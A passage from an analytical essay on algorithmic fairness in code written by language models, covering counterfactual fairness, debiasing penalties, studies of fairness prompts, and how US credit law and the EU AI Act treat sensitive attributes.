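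Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked crowdworkers which inputs were fair to use. This makes omission more flexible, because a programmer can also drop postcodes if most people object to them. But the crowdworkers still judge inputs one at a time, and a learning algorithm can combine several acceptable inputs into a good guess at someone's race.

Kusner and colleagues proposed a different standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a decision must stay the same in an imagined world where the person belonged to another group. The tests in the coding studies sound similar, but they change only one field of a record. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as taking the causal relationships among attributes into account. If belonging to group B makes people more likely to live in district 2, then changing an applicant's group may also change the district,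 and therefore the bank's decision. The bank's program could therefore fail this standard even though it passes the simpler test.

Counterfactual fairness is hard to check because someone has to know the causal relationships. Comparing approval rates would be much easier, and the 2022 paper argues that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disagrees, arguing that neither standard implies the other, even approximately. If that is right, equal approval rates can't show that a program is counterfactually fair.

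### Uses that need the sensitive attribute

To discover the gap in the example, the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. A script can use that information for checking without giving it to the predictor:

```python
features = ["income", "savings", "loan_amount"]
model.fit(train[features], train["repaid"])

test["approved"] = model.predict(test[features])
print(test.groupby("race")["approved"].mean())
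```

Race is not an input to the predictor. The last line prints the approval rate for each racial group, so a programmer can see whether the rates differ. Bui and colleagues' method should not count this script as biased, because race doesn't influence the prediction.

Reducing a gap usually requires the attribute too. Cherepanova and colleagues describe three established approaches, which are to remove bias from the training data, to add a fairness constraint during training, or to adjust the finished predictions. A common form of the second approach adds a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

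total loss = prediction error + *λ* × |average score for A − average score for B|

The number *λ* sets how much the gap matters compared with accuracy. In the bank example, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the scores for the two districts. Group A's average is 0.8*s*₁ + 0.2*s*₂ and group B's is 0.2*s*₁ + 0.8*s*₂, so the gap in average scores is

0.6 × (*s*₁ − *s*₂) = 0.6 × (0.64 − 0.46) = 0.108

As *λ* rises, training pushes both scores towards 0.55, the overall approval rate, and the gap towards zero. The finished predictor uses only the district, but training required the group column to calculate the penalty. Because the scores converge, this predictor can no longer distinguish between applicants. A real predictor would have other inputs and could rely more on those less related to group membership.

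Adjusting the finished predictions can mean setting a different cutoff for each group. The program then needs an applicant's group to make the decision, and may treat two otherwise identical people differently. That violates unawareness and would count as bias in most of the coding studies.

A blanket ban in a prompt could block all of these uses. Bui and colleagues' most successful instruction was not to use the listed attributes, and it did not limit the ban to particular uses. A model could obey by writing a script that drops the race column as soon as it loads the data, but that script could not compare approval rates by race. Bui and colleagues did not test a narrower instruction to keep race for measuring results but not use it as an input to the predictor.

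In their experiment, a ban on using sensitive attributes would probably have blocked very little of value. None of the 180 pipelines they checked by hand used a sensitive attribute in a fairness technique. They checked ten pipelines from each of nine models with the plain prompt, and another ten from each with the ban and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Zero cases in 180 suggests that the overall rate was below about 2%. Ten pipelines are much weaker evidence about one model with one prompt, since a model that used such a technique a quarter of the time would still produce none in ten attempts about 6% of the time.

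The prompts also did not include a requirement for similar results across groups, so there was little reason for the models to use fairness techniques. In the skin-cancer experiment by Richter and colleagues, AIDE used such techniques when the prompt suggested them.

There is little evidence on whether fairness prompts improve results for groups. Listing or naming the attributes worked best in the experiments by Bui and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. But neither team compared groups' approval rates before and after, so we don't know whether the near-zero bias scores came with smaller gaps in those rates. Richter and colleagues measured results by group and found no improvement, but they asked the agents for fairness across skin tones and did not tell them to leave a column out.

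Cherepanova and colleagues report more equal approval rates for women and men, but their models made the predictions directly instead of writing code. In one of their methods, the model predicts outcomes for a batch of people, calculates the shares of women and of men who got the favourable label, and changes some predictions if the shares are far apart. This method would be impossible if the prompt left out each person's sex.

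### Attributes that matter for some decisions

Sometimes a decision should depend on the attribute. For example, a function that calculates a child's dose of medicine should use age, but a test that changes only age would wrongly flag it as biased. Some of the coding studies therefore exempt attributes that are relevant to the task.

Other cases are open to dispute. Bui and colleagues count age, sex and region as sensitive when a program predicts medical insurance charges, but treat body-mass index and smoking as ordinary inputs. Older people tend to have higher medical costs, so a predictor without age would probably be less accurate. But accuracy doesn't settle whether an insurer should charge them more, which is a question about how to share costs.

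Age is the attribute in six of the 20 combinations of dataset and attribute in Bui and colleagues' experiment, so these choices could affect their averages. The main result for pipelines would still hold. If every pipeline had used age, and each combination counted equally, the average for the other 14 would be at least 82%, compared with about 88% overall. The figure for conditional statements is less secure, because on the same extreme assumption it would fall from 59% to about 41%.

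### Sensitive attributes in US credit law

*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) describes unawareness, which means leaving the protected attribute out, as the only approach that could be considered consistent with the law. This is nearly true for race and sex in American lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Under its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Separate cutoffs for racial groups would therefore be very hard to justify. Lenders may still use otherwise barred information in a self-test, which leaves some room for checking results by group.

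Age has its own rules. A lender may use it as a predictive variable in a credit-scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", if the system treats applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. In any other system, which the regulation calls "judgmental", a lender may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness. For example, it may ask how soon an applicant will retire to judge whether their income will last as long as the loan.

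Under this distinction, if-else rules that a language model invents could not give points for age directly, because they are not derived from data on borrowers. A trained predictor could use age, but only if the lender validates the system and makes sure that it does not mark older applicants down. Adding "age" to a list of columns does not meet either condition. Bui and colleagues cite the 1974 act to explain their choice of decisions, but they count any use of age in the credit task as bias, which is stricter than the regulation.

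Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, which allows people to challenge a neutral policy if it harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this "effects test". A neutral input now breaks the rules only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

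Before the change, a rejected applicant from district 2 could have pointed to the 60-point gap, and the bank would have had to justify its use of the district. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to show that the bank chose the district to disadvantage group B. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the older approach, disparate impact, still applies to many home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unchanged.

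The new rule may not last. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

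### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law deals more directly with the use of sensitive data to correct bias. The original AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems process "special categories" of personal data for this purpose. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

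An organisation may process the data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed a weaker test of necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

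The AI Act permits organisations to use sensitive data to address bias only as an exception. Bui and colleagues overstate this when they write that rules like the Act "actively encourage" organisations to collect such data for removing bias and for audits. Still, a bank that met the conditions could lawfully use ethnic origin to measure the gap between groups or to calculate a training penalty. If a programmer told the model never to use ethnic origin, the script it wrote might do neither.
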